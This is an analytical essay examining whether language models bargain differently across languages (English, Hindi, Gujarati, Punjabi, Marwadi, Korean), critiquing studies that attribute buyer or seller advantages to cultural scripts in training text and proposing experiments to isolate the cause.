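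TERMS-Bench already has much of what this test needs. One version replaces the abstract product with 831 items in 14 categories, taken from the Amazon price data that Xia and colleagues collected, and keeps the same scripted opponent. Zhang and colleagues report the overall performance of 11 models in this version, but not how the gap between buying and selling varied by category. The categories also differ in their price ranges, so a fair test would give every product the same range and limits. If the buyer share then varied with the viewpoint of the text about each product, the data argument would have correctly predicted a difference within English. If changing the product made no difference, the data argument would need another explanation for why English-speaking models favour buyers in one game and sellers in another.

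## Whether the split changes with the language

Experiments in English have given conflicting results about which role does better, but a weaker form of the cultural argument could still be true. Buyers might do better in English than they would in another language under the same rules, even in games where sellers usually come out ahead. Few researchers have compared languages to test this. Sinha and colleagues did so twice, finding large differences in January and, in the revised version, small ones that could easily be due to chance. A newer experiment in English and Korean found a large difference, but the models paid less in Korean than in English.

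### More games, smaller differences

Sinha and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 7 January 2026. For the revised version, they dropped Marwadi and ran each pairing of models 30 times per language in each type of game, instead of ten. With twelve pairings, three types of game and four languages, that makes 4,320 games, including 360 buying-and-selling games per language. They also added significance tests and corrected them for the number of comparisons. Four languages make six pairs, so without the correction, a 5% risk of a false alarm for each pair would mean roughly a one-in-four risk of at least one.

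The revision probably dates from April 2026 or earlier. Its abstract, which names only three Indian languages, appears on the websites of two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, and ICLR (2026) lists a workshop on 26 April.

The table compares the buyer's average gain in the two versions.

| Language condition | January version, out of 20 | Revised version, out of 20 | Revised buyer share |
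|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.1 | 12.9 | 64% |
| Hindi | 12.5 | 11.8 | 59% |
| Gujarati | 11.6 | 12.1 | 60% |
| Punjabi | 8.9 | 11.8 | 59% |
| Marwadi | 7.7 | not run | – |

In the revised version, buyers took well over half of the surplus in all four languages. Sinha and colleagues compared the languages with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the deals by the buyer's gain and checks whether the high or low ranks cluster in one language. The result was *H* = 1.52 (*p* = 0.678). If language had no effect, differences at least this large would appear about two-thirds of the time.

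English still has the highest average of the four languages, as the cultural argument predicts. But it would come first a quarter of the time even if language had no effect.

The biggest change is in Punjabi, where the gap with English fell from 4.2 points to 1.1. If the 30 runs include the original ten, buyers in the 20 newer runs must have averaged about 13, much the same as in the newer English games. If all 30 are new, the January figure for Punjabi was a poor guide to the results of further games.

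The revised version leaves out Marwadi, which showed the largest difference in January, so that result has not had the same test. One weak model, GPT-3.5, probably accounts for about half of the difference. In the January games, it lost an average of 7.5 to 12.1 units as a seller in English, depending on the buyer, but nearly broke even in Marwadi. Since it was the seller in a quarter of the games, that improvement alone would lower the buyer's average gain by about 2.6 points, out of a total difference of 5.4.

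### Which claims changed

In January, Sinha and colleagues wrote that the choice of language "can shift outcomes more strongly than changing models". Their own figures already contradicted this for buying and selling, where results differed far more between models than between languages. They dropped the claim from the revised abstract, along with the statement that language reallocates the surplus. They now write that language "is correlated to negotiation outcomes", and call for "linguistically-grounded" rather than "culturally-aware" evaluation. The experiment also no longer includes Marwadi, which had been the main support for the trader stereotype.

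The larger sample and the tests still showed other effects of language, on how long the models bargained, how often they accepted offers in the ultimatum game and how much they traded in the resource game.

Sinha and colleagues also checked whether the ultimatum game results depended on the prompt. They reworded the prompt in two ways, and in a third version they wrote it in the language of the conversation. The table gives the acceptance rate, followed by the proposer's average payoff out of 100.

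| Prompt | English | Hindi | Gujarati | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rewording | 93% / 64 | 88% / 61 | 78% / 64 | 70% / 75 |
| Second rewording | 93% / 63 | 89% / 59 | 73% / 59 | 76% / 68 |
| Written in the language itself | 92% / 61 | 84% / 58 | 75% / 58 | 69% / 62 |

Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English with all three prompts. In Hindi, the drop was significant only when the prompt itself was in Hindi. The proposer's payoff differed significantly between languages only with the first rewording, where proposers did unusually well in Punjabi. That advantage disappeared when the prompt itself was in Punjabi.

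The resource game also shows that language can change how models bargain while barely changing how the gains are divided. In the January version, models traded 10–18% more in the Indian languages than in English, but the first player's average payoff stayed between 29.0 and 29.8 out of a total of 60 in all five languages.

### How large a shift could have gone unnoticed

A result that isn't significant can mean that there is no effect or that the sample was too small to detect it. In the revised version, the buyer's gain had a standard deviation of up to about 12 points, and each language had about 320 deals. If *s* is the standard deviation and *n* the number of deals per language, the standard error of the difference between two languages is

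*s* × √(2/*n*) = 12 × √(2/320) ≈ 0.95 points

To have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. That is roughly 2.5 points out of 20, or 12 to 13 percentage points of the buyer share. Correcting for several comparisons raises the threshold somewhat.

Differences as large as those between English and Punjabi or Marwadi in January would almost certainly have shown up. A true difference of 1.1 points, the largest in the revised version, would have reached significance only about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −0.8 to 3.0 points. The revised results are therefore compatible with no effect and with a buyer share up to 15 percentage points higher in English than in Hindi.

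This approximation treats every game as independent, so it could be too high or too low. Most of the spread in the buyer's gain comes from which model is selling. Every language had the same pairings, so a comparison within each pairing would remove this spread and might detect a shift of little more than 1 point for these models. For language models in general, the effective sample is much smaller than the number of games, because all the games come from four models and language seems to have shifted the results of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 in opposite directions.

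### In Korean, the sellers gave more ground

In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) compared bargaining in English and Korean using a much newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. They took 12 items from the Craigslist collection, two each from housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics, and translated the listings into Korean. Gemini played both buyer and seller, each with a private target price. The seller opened at the listing price, and the two alternated for up to 16 turns.

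Eom and Khandwekar also told some buyers to be cooperative and concede readily, told others to be headstrong and concede slowly, and gave the rest no such instruction. Half of the sellers were told that they needed cash quickly. Three runs of every combination produced 432 negotiations, of which 430 were usable.

The models reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. The difference was significant after correction (*p* = 0.004). Agreed prices were lower in Korean. On a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's, they averaged 0.51 in English and 0.26 in Korean. If the buyer's target were $100 and the seller's were $200, these averages would be prices of $151 and $126.

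| Seller | Buyer | Deals, English | Deals, Korean | Price, English | Price, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No urgency | Cooperative | 100% | 97% | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| No urgency | Neutral | 11% | 50% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| No urgency | Headstrong | 14% | 28% | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Needs cash | Cooperative | 97% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Needs cash | Neutral | 39% | 97% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Needs cash | Headstrong | 54% | 92% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

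Buyers opened at almost the same price in both languages, so the difference arose later in the bargaining. In Korean, sellers came down by an additional 35% of the distance between the two targets, while buyers came up by 9% less. Both changes helped the buyer. The Korean conversations were less than half a turn longer on average, so their length does not explain the changes in price.

Another model, Qwen3.7 Flash, labelled the politeness of each turn. Refusals and counteroffers can offend, and sellers softened 11.7% of theirs in Korean, compared with 3.6% in English. Buyers softened about half of theirs in both languages. This fits the January suggestion that manners of speech affect a bargain, though here the extra politeness coincided with weaker selling. But Eom and Khandwekar treat the labels as descriptive. They did not have people check them systematically, and the study's design does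 not show that politeness caused the concessions.

The direction of the difference is hard to explain with the cultural argument. If English text shows consumers getting a good deal unusually often, buyers should do worse when the same model bargains in Korean. A defender could say that Korean text favours customers even more strongly, but would need evidence from the text itself. Without that evidence, the same argument could be used to explain a difference in either direction.

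The effect also looks larger than any in the revised results of Sinha and colleagues. If the targets were the two sides' true limits, a shift of 0.25 would equal 5 points on a surplus of 20, twice the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. The comparison is rough, because targets are not the same as limits and the goods, models and languages all differ.

### Different deals, different prices

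The average prices cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, and the language affected which negotiations did. For neutral buyers facing a seller in no hurry, the English average comes from four deals and the Korean average from 18. The overall averages of 0.51 and 0.26 give each of the six combinations equal weight, but weighting each deal equally changes them to 0.64 and 0.29. The two averages also cover different items, because only two of the 12 items produced deals in every condition. Eom and Khandwekar therefore warn against concluding that buyers generally get better prices in Korean.

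Selection does not necessarily exaggerate the gap, though. In 28 of the 32 failed English negotiations between neutral buyers and unhurried sellers, the buyer treated its target as a hard limit and walked away, usually within eight turns. If those buyers had stayed and agreed to pay more than their target, the average English price could have been even higher.

This problem mostly doesn't affect the results for cooperative buyers, who almost always reached a deal in both languages. They paid 0.24 less in Korean when the seller was in no hurry and 0.32 less when the seller needed cash. One missing deal in 36 cannot produce gaps that large. This is the experiment's best evidence that language affected the price, although each average covers only 12 items and Eom and Khandwekar give no margin of error for the separate combinations.

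However, the cooperative buyers' results are also the most likely to be distorted by translation. These buyers were told to concede readily, in Korean in one condition and in English in the other. If the Korean wording sounds a little less accommodating, they would hold out for longer and pay less, whatever Korean text about shopping is like. The neutral buyers with unhurried sellers had no such instruction, so their results avoid this problem, but they made only four deals in English. Every combination in the table has at least one of these two problems.

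Selection affects the concessions less because Eom and Khandwekar also measured them in failed negotiations, but the translated instructions can still influence them.

Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash on both sides to see whether the pattern was specific to Gemini. Agreement rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean, but the margin of error for the difference reached zero. Sellers again conceded more in Korean, by 12% of the distance between the targets, while buyers' concessions hardly changed. Agreed prices averaged 0.58 in English and 0.39 in Korean. With Qwen, even cooperative buyers often failed to reach a deal, so selection could bias its average prices more than Gemini's. In 12 of the Korean negotiations, the models used English.

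### Negotiating in German, thinking in English

A model may work in a different language from the one the conversation is in. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) used translated prompts to have models negotiate with copies of themselves in English, German and Italian. They then checked which language the models used in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

Models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen-3 and GPT-OSS, answered in the right language almost every time but reasoned mostly in English. They reasoned in German only 6% of the time when the game was in German, and in Italian 3% of the time when it was in Italian. Claude 4 reasoned in the game's language 84% of the time for both German and Italian. OpenAI does not reveal GPT-5's reasoning, so Hakimov and colleagues could not check it. One Llama model mixed eight languages while working on a German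 task.

A model that plans its offers in English may follow an English script whatever language it bargains in. Its prices would then differ little between languages, even if the scripts in the training text differed a lot. This might explain why Sinha and colleagues found no significant difference in their revised results. Their four models have no separate reasoning mode, but NegotiationArena asks every model to write private reasoning alongside its offers, and the models may have written that reasoning in English even when told to bargain in Hindi.

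*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes how Garcia and colleagues used further training to shift a model's reasoning into German, French, Italian or Spanish with little loss of performance. Post-training therefore partly determines whether a model tends to think in English, so two models pretrained on the same text could differ in this tendency.

Hakimov and colleagues' three games cannot show whether language favours buyers or sellers, because none of them is a sale. In the first, two players divide books, hats and balls that each player values differently. In the second, they rearrange objects on two grids until the grids match, and in the third they choose what to keep aboard a sinking balloon. The scores reward good joint results and following the rules, not a larger share for one side.

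A model's competence can vary between languages, even large European ones. With reasoning on, GPT-5 averaged 95 out of 100 in English, 94 in German and 88 in Italian. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 72 in English, 57 in German and 58 in Italian. In the game of dividing objects, its score fell from 59 in English to 29 in Italian. Some of these losses may come from misplaced formatting rather than poor bargaining, since a model also loses points when it breaks the rules and ends a game early.

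### What else changes with the language

When a comparison switches languages, other things change too. Some of these changes can hide a real effect, while others can produce one unrelated to cultural scripts.

The prompts of Sinha and colleagues are more likely to hide an effect of language. Their main prompts are the same in every condition except for the sentence that sets the language, so a model reads the English words "buyer" and "seller" before it writes any Hindi, and these words may activate the English cultural script. In the ultimatum game, Hindi significantly lowered acceptance only when the prompts were fully translated, so the language of the prompt can matter. That result does not show how translated prompts would affect the price of object X.

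As in January, the English baseline lacks the added sentence, so part of any gap between English and Hindi could come from that sentence. The averages for the three Indian languages, which all have the sentence, are within 0.3 points of one another.

Eom and Khandwekar avoided both problems by translating the roles, items and instructions, and by not telling the models which language to use. But their Korean version still describes an American marketplace, with American locations and prices in dollars. If a Korean bargaining script depends on familiar goods, prices and places, negotiating over a sofa in the United States may not activate it.

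Translation can also change a listing's tone. Gemini, which translated the listings into Korean, added friendly closing lines, such as an invitation to message the seller, to four of the 12 descriptions. Eom and Khandwekar removed these lines because they would have made the Korean sellers seem warmer. They also rewrote four descriptions in the clipped style common in Korean adverts, because the translations all had the same polite endings. Only one Korean speaker checked the texts, so smaller differences in tone could remain.

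In both experiments, the buyer and the seller always speak the same language, so a lower price in Korean could come from a softer seller, a firmer buyer or how they respond to each other. The offers suggest that the seller changed more, but a seller's concessions depend partly on what the buyer says.

Differences in competence are the hardest to remove, because models learn a language less well when they have seen less text in it. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of reasoning in 43 languages, Claude was 5.1 percentage points less accurate in Thai than in English, at more than twice the cost. GPT was 5.3 points less accurate in Greek than in German. In the ultimatum game, models most often failed to agree in Gujarati and Punjabi, which have much less text online than Hindi, so confusion could explain that pattern as easily as culture could.

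Weaker competence may also change who gains, because a seller that loses track of its costs or a buyer that forgets its budget helps the other side.

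## Whether the text and the cultures are as the argument assumes

The January explanation from Sinha and colleagues depends on two factual claims. The first is that English text over-represents Western consumers looking for a good deal, while commercial text in Indian languages describes bazaar trading. The second is that people in these cultures bargain this differently. Researchers can check both claims without running any games, but the January paper cites no counts of texts or shoppers to support either.

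### How much text each language has

Models learn mostly from web text, and English is by far the most common language on the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%.

Indian languages have far less text online than English. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that many developers use for training text, collected 2.14 billion web pages in August 2026. Gujarati was the main language of 0.0127% of them, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automated report on the archive's statistics. That is about 270,000 pages for a language with some 65 million native speakers. If English has roughly the same share of pages as of websites, the archive collected nearly 4,000 English pages for every Gujarati one.

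*Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a collection of web images and text in Indian languages, gives a rough idea of how the amounts of text in these languages compare. The table shows the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read) in each language's captions, alongside the results of Sinha and colleagues. The last two columns show how far the buyer's average gain, out of 20, fell below the English figure.

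| Language | Caption text, millions of tokens | Gap with English, January version | Gap with English, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 379 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Gujarati | 11.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Punjabi | 2.5 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Marwadi | no figure | 5.4 | not run |

Marwadi probably has less web text than Punjabi, but separate figures for Marwadi are hard to find. Language-detection programs still perform poorly on many languages, and they could easily mistake Marwadi for Hindi, which uses the same script.

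If so, the January gaps grew as the amount of text shrank. If models learned a bargaining script from text in each language, the effect should, if anything, be clearest in Hindi, where they had the most text to learn from. Poor command of a language, or a stereotype learned from English, would fit the January order better. But four languages would fall into that order by chance one time in 24, and in the revised version the gaps no longer follow the amount of text.

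These figures describe the web in recent years, not the text used to train GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku. Developers also filter the text they collect, and one common filter discards text to which a reference model assigns low probability. *Chitrakshara* warns that when the reference model was trained on English, this filter removes a disproportionate amount of text in Indian languages. Indian languages could therefore make up an even smaller share of the training data than of the web.

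### Where a model could have met a Marwadi trader

A small amount of text could still teach a bargaining style if enough of it recorded bargains, but people haggle aloud and seldom write it down. *The Evolving Landscape of Indic Language Pre-training Corpora*, Kunchukuttan's survey of public training text for Indian languages, lists conversations and transcripts of spontaneous speech among the material still missing. If one Gujarati page in a thousand recorded a bargain, the August crawl would contain about 270 such pages, and there might be only a handful in Marwadi.

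English text about the Marwaris is a more likely source. Sinha and colleagues cite an English-language book, Thomas Timberg's *The Marwaris: From Traders to Industrialists* (1978), to document the trader stereotype.

The boundary between English text and Indian text is also less clear than the argument assumes. The verified part of Sangraha, a large public collection for Indian languages, contains more English from Indian sources (7.9 billion words) than Hindi (7.5 billion). English text therefore includes some Indian shoppers and merchants.

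English content also enters Indian-language text through translation. As Kunchukuttan describes, Sangraha's developers machine-translated all of English Wikipedia into 14 languages. The translations came to 90 billion tokens, against 64 billion in the verified part of the collection. A model trained on such text learns Hindi sentences with English content. Nobody outside the companies knows how much translated text went into the commercial models that played the bargaining games.

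Even ordinary web pages mix languages. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes a very large multilingual collection, reports that in documents labelled as Hindi, a language detector identified 87% of the text segments as Hindi. The figure for English was 94%.

### Who writes about buying and selling

The argument depends less on the amount of English text than on whether that text favours buyers or sellers. The closest available measurements are of register, the type of writing, such as news, instructions or advertising.

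*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a predecessor of *HPLT 3.0*. The dataset's developers used an automatic classifier to sort documents into nine main registers. Of the English documents, 27.1% were informative description, 10.8% informative persuasion and 1.8% how-to text.

The class totals are too coarse to settle whether sellers' copy or advice to buyers is more common. Text written to sell belongs to the persuasion class, and step-by-step buying guides would be how-to text, so comparing the two classes suggests that sellers' copy might far outnumber advice to buyers, the reverse of what the argument needs. But the persuasion class also includes opinion writing such as editorials, and consumer reviews and general advice can fall into other classes.

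They do show that the mix of genres can vary between languages, as the argument requires. *HPLT 3.0* lists English among the languages that depart from the usual mix, because 33% of its documents describe a thing or a person. But describing a phone is different from telling a story about someone getting a discount on it, so the 33% figure doesn't show how common such stories are.

A text's author and its viewpoint can also differ. A shop's advert for 30% off describes a gain for the buyer and shows a seller cutting the price before anyone asks, so a model that read millions of such adverts might learn that sellers give discounts. Consumer advice often explains how car dealers start with a high price and pretend to consult a manager, so it could teach a model to sell. Counting who wrote each page would therefore not be enough to show which side the text favours.

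*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer classification, sorting 200 billion tokens of cleaned English web text into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, which include product pages and user reviews. A large model labelled a sample of pages, and small classifiers trained on those labels sorted the rest. Topic and format were almost unrelated, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that one determines the other. Knowing that a page is about cars therefore does little to predict whether it is an advert or a review.

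In the same work, Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of text categories that would most improve small models on two standard tests, letting any category grow to as much as 6.5 times its natural share. The best mix for a test of common sense contained many more tutorials, while the best mix for a test of academic knowledge gave more weight to academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Two companies that started from the same crawl could therefore train their models on very different amounts of consumer advice.

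Nobody appears to have counted how many of the negotiations in a large training corpus take the buyer's side, how many take the seller's, and who comes out ahead. The tools for such a count exist, and *Register Always Matters* (2025) describes small models each trained on a single register. But the existing register labels cannot replace the count, because a product page or a review may contain no negotiation. The claim that English text over-represents consumers looking for a deal remains a plausible guess.

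### Businesspeople in twenty cultures

The evidence about people is better. In *Finding Potential Speed Bumps and Pitfalls in Buyer–Seller Negotiations in Twenty Cultures*, Graham, Mahdavi and Fatehi-Rad (2020) analysed data, collected over 36 years, from simulated sales in which 1,198 businesspeople each bargained with someone from their own cultural group.

In the simulation that Graham (1998) describes in *International Commercial Negotiations*, a buyer and a seller negotiate prices for three products. Each has a private sheet showing their own profit at every price. They have 15 minutes to prepare and up to an hour to talk, with no money or grades at stake. They can raise their combined profit by giving way on one product in return for a better price on another, so the game is not purely a contest over one price.

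For each group, Graham and colleagues estimated the effect of a negotiator's role on profit, controlling for how cooperatively both sides bargained. A positive coefficient means that buyers earned more. The table covers eleven of the twenty groups. The last column is a rough conversion into units of profit, calculated as twice the coefficient times the standard deviation of profits. This works because half of the participants played each role.

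| Group | Coefficient | Average profit | Buyers' approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.45 | 43.1 | 12 |
| South Korea | 0.44 | 42.4 | 10 |
| Japan | 0.43 | 47.9 | 7 |
| Philippines | 0.29 | 42.8 | 7 |
| France | 0.29 | 45.5 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 0.29 | 47.2 | 5 |
| Taiwan | 0.22 | 42.2 | 5 |
| United States | 0.19 | 44.9 | 4 |
| Canada, English-speaking | 0.18 | 45.2 | 4 |
| Guangzhou, China | 0.05 | 42.9 | 2 |
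| Tianjin, China | −0.09 | 46.1 | −2 |

Buyers earned significantly more than sellers at the 5% level in seven of the twenty groups: Mexico, South Korea, Japan, the Philippines, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Sellers did not earn significantly more than buyers in any group.

Buyers came out ahead in all three groups that mainly speak English, which gives the cultural argument some support. The average coefficient for those groups was 0.22, against 0.15 for the other seventeen. But buyers also led outside the English-speaking world, and their lead was much larger in Japan and South Korea. On the rough conversion, American buyers took about 52% of the combined profit and South Korean buyers about 56%.

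*Buyer-Seller Negotiations Around the Pacific Rim* (1988), an earlier comparison in this line of research, reported results in the same direction. In the same kind of simulation with 138 American, 54 Taiwanese, 42 Japanese and 38 Korean businesspeople, buyers earned more than sellers in the Japanese and Korean groups. The 2020 analysis probably includes most of these people, so it extends the earlier study rather than independently replicating it.

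Graham and colleagues connect the Japanese result to hierarchy. Japanese sellers typically make a long presentation and then accept the buyer's wishes, trusting the buyer to look after them in the long run. This cultural script clearly favours buyers because sellers defer to them, whether or not the buyers hunt for bargains. If models learned it, buyers would have a larger advantage in Japanese or Korean than in English. The lower prices that Eom and Khandwekar found when Gemini bargained in Korean fit this script better than they fit the January argument.

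The human data can also be used to test the national scores that Sinha and colleagues used to contrast India with the United States. Graham and colleagues expected the negotiator's role to matter more in cultures that put relationships first. Across the twenty groups, however, the role coefficient correlated at only 0.14 with collectivism (the opposite of individualism) and −0.04 with power distance. A 1994 analysis of eleven groups had found a link between culture and the role's effect, but the link faded when the researchers added nine more groups. With twenty groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a modest link could still exist.

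None of these participants bargained in India, which the researchers name as a prominent gap. According to the research review *Culture and Negotiation*, much of what is known about negotiation comes from American and northern European samples. So there is no comparable human result for Hindi, Gujarati, Punjabi or Marwadi speakers. The participants were also managers on business courses, who may bargain quite differently from people buying vegetables or a used car.

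### Does a bazaar favour the merchant?

The best-known account of bazaar trade does not clearly favour either side. In *The Bazaar Economy* (1978), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described a market in a Moroccan town where reliable information about prices and quality was scarce and valuable. Sellers usually know the goods better than customers, so customers protect themselves by returning to the same traders and bargaining at length over quality and quantity as well as price. Geertz saw these regular partners as equals and opponents, with neither dependent on the other.

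A bazaar script could help either a seller who knows the goods or a buyer who has haggled since childhood. Knowledge of the goods should matter little in NegotiationArena, because object X has no quality to inspect. A model could copy only how people behave in a bazaar, such as a customer's respect for an expert merchant, and that respect might be no stronger than the customer's habit of offering half the asking price.

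Posted prices are just as ambiguous. People who grow up with price tags may learn to compare shops and demand discounts, or they may learn to pay the marked price. Posted prices also exist outside the West. Indian law requires packaged goods to carry a maximum retail price, so plenty of Hindi text about shopping must describe purchases without haggling.

The table lists six lessons a model could plausibly draw from such text, and who would gain from each in a game where the seller moves first.

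| Source of the script | Lesson | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| English, bargain hunting | Ask for a discount and expect to get one | Buyer |
| English, posted prices | Treat the stated price as final | Seller |
| English, assertive negotiation | Open with a bold demand | Seller |
| Bazaar, expert merchant | Defer to the seller's judgment | Seller |
| Bazaar, practised customer | Counter low and keep going | Buyer |
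| Bazaar, lasting relationship | Find a price that both can live with | Neither |

Pairing each English lesson with each bazaar lesson gives nine combinations. Only two predict the January result, in which buyers did better in English than in Indian languages. Four predict the opposite, and three predict no clear difference. The words "consumer" and "bazaar" are therefore little help by themselves in predicting which language favours buyers. The counts are not probabilities, though, since some lessons may be much more common in text than others.

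Sinha and colleagues moved between these lessons in the January paper. Before presenting any results, they wrote that English text over-represents "competitive Western negotiations", and predicted assertive bargaining in English and balanced outcomes in Indian languages. After presenting the sales in which buyers won, they changed the phrase to "Western consumer negotiations" and wrote that the bazaar text reflected respect for "seller expertise". They counted the sellers' lead in Marwadi and Punjabi as strong support for their prediction, although they had predicted balanced outcomes in those languages.

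Sinha and colleagues applied the same prediction to their other two games. In the ultimatum game, players in the English condition accepted 98% of proposals, which they took as support because it reflected Western norms of fairness. They also counted the cautious trading of English-speaking models in the resource game as support. The prediction was right about the proposer's lead in the ultimatum game. But if assertive, fair and cautious behaviour can all confirm the theory, it does not predict in advance which direction the effect will take.

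### An answer from who bothers to write

Defenders can argue, more convincingly than by appealing to national character, that buyers have more reason than sellers to write about their bargains. A shopper who talks a dealer down by $2,000 has a good story to post online, while a dealer who talks a customer up by that much has good reason to keep quiet. Written accounts of bargains would then favour buyers whatever happens in shops. This version of the argument predicts, before anyone runs a game, that models will favour buyers in English. Laboratory results with businesspeople cannot refute it, because models learn from written accounts rather than from behaviour.

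But the same incentive exists in every language whose speakers discuss shopping online, so buyers should have an advantage in Hindi as well as in English, as both versions of the experiment found. To explain a difference between languages, defenders would have to show that buyers' success stories make up a larger share of commercial text in English than in the other language.

They could also point out that the January claim, whatever its origin, was a definite prediction before the revised experiment tested it. Buyers again earned the most in English, though the margin could easily be due to chance.

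## How training data could be shown to be the cause

Researchers don't have a count of the bargains in a training corpus, so they have compared prices between languages and between companies' models. Neither comparison can isolate the effect of training text, because several other things also change.

### One difference, several causes

Suppose the buyer share is 5 points lower in Hindi than in English. In the simplest case, that difference is a sum:

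difference = *T* + *C* + *P* + *I*

*T* is the effect of how text in each language describes buying and selling. *C* is the effect of the model's weaker command of Hindi, *P* is the effect of less thorough post-training in Hindi, and *I* is the effect of the wording of the instructions. The cultural argument is only about *T*, but a total of −5 could mean that *T* is −5 and the others are zero, or that *T* is +3 and the others add up to −8. Playing more games would measure the total more precisely but would not separate these effects. Comparing different companies' models has the same problem, which is why Liang and Xu could not say what made their nine models differ.

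Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, separated two of these causes, the language of the prompt and the user's stated country. Three models gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, and other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The prompts were in English or the user's language, and either named the user's country or did not. When prompts in both languages named the country, switching from English to the user's language moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score 0.14 points towards collectivism and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score 0.14 points towards individualism. GPT-5.4's score did not change significantly.

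These shifts are small, and neither would stay statistically significant after a strict correction for testing three models. If they are real, the language of a prompt does not shift every model in the same direction. The design would also be useful for studying the Marwadi result, where a single sentence changed both the language and the identity of the speaker.

Language can bring cultural content with it. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), a judge model could match most answers to the culture of their original language even after the answers were translated into English. The paper's explanation is that this depends on how much text about a culture exists in its language, but the translation test did not examine that hypothesis.

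The table sets out five designs that would separate the causes better.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What the training-text explanation predicts | What its rivals predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stage of training | Pre-training text, network, game | The split is uneven before post-training | Post-training: it becomes uneven only afterwards |
| The side that fine-tuning text takes | Starting model, amount of text, rules | Buyer-side text raises the buyer share and seller-side text lowers it | Prompts and rules: no change. Capability: a better-trained model gains in both roles |
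| The commercial text in pre-training | Network, total amount of text, post-training | The split follows the text | Post-training: any difference disappears after identical post-training |
| Nothing; researchers trace replies to documents | The finished model | Influential documents show one side winning bargains | Capability: they mostly teach arithmetic or general language |
| The languages of the instructions and the conversation, separately | Model, goods, price limits | The split follows the language of the conversation | Prompts: it follows the language of the instructions |

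### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A base model has been through pre-training but not post-training. If pre-training text causes a buyer's advantage, the base model should already have it.

A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so it may not be able to play the game. Researchers could instead give it an unfinished negotiation in which the seller has asked for 55 and the buyer has offered 42, then measure the probability it assigns to 54 and to 48 as the seller's next price. They could run the same test on the finished assistant.

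*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for politics, using three families of models with public training data. The researchers had other models classify samples of the training documents, then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with the answers of the models trained on them. The correlation was 0.88, and most base models showed the link before post-training.

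A study like this would supply the missing count of bargains, but it would still be correlational. It couldn't separate the effect of pre-training text from that of post-training, because opinions that are common in text may also be common among the people who write and rate post-training examples. Ceron and colleagues found that the positions expressed in the pre-training collections were very similar, even though the team had chosen models whose data barely overlapped. If commercial text is equally uniform, differences in web text are unlikely to explain why Qwen3-Max favours buyers and GPT-5.2 favours sellers.

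Researchers should test the model after each stage of post-training. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that models' stances on political topics settled while the models were learning to imitate example conversations, and that further training on people's preferences between answers hardly changed those stances.

### Teaching a model to haggle

A more direct test is to fine-tune copies of one model on text that takes the buyer's or the seller's side. *AgreeMate* (Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally, 2024) was an early attempt that trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as a buyer, a seller and a generalist. But the training dialogues were about dividing objects between two people and didn't involve prices.

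They reported that training went smoothly and printed one negotiation, in which the specialists settled on $8 for a car charger, but they did not report how the specialists split the surplus. Without this training, small Llama models tended to favour the buyer and large ones leaned slightly towards the seller. A test of a 3-billion-parameter specialist buyer would therefore need to compare it with the same model before training.

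Bergemann and colleagues did measure how buyers and sellers split the surplus. They had DeepSeek-R1 bargain with itself over goods from Craigslist and Amazon, then trained two Qwen3 models to imitate both sides of the negotiations. Each Qwen model bargained against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini before and after this training. The table shows the Qwen model's share of the surplus on completed deals. The last column shows the buyer's share, averaged over the games in which Qwen bought and those in which it sold.

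| Opponent | Qwen3-8B as buyer | Qwen3-8B as seller | Average buyer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22% → 41% | 33% → 61% | 45% → 40% |
| o3-mini | 11% → 36% | 25% → 65% | 43% → 36% |

Imitation made Qwen much better as both buyer and seller, as a gain in capability would also have done. But it helped the seller more, so the average split moved in sellers' favour even though the training text covered both sides. One likely reason is that the seller posts a list price before bargaining starts. In a separate tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing.

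Some of the shift may also come from a change in which negotiations ended in a deal. After imitation, the larger Qwen model closed 49% of possible sales to GPT-4.1, down from 97%.

The model did more than memorise prices. On the cheapest fifth of goods, Qwen3-8B's share when buying from o3-mini rose from 2% to 32%, although its training had not included o3-mini. Text can therefore teach a model a bargaining habit that carries over to new opponents, which must be true for the cultural explanation to hold.

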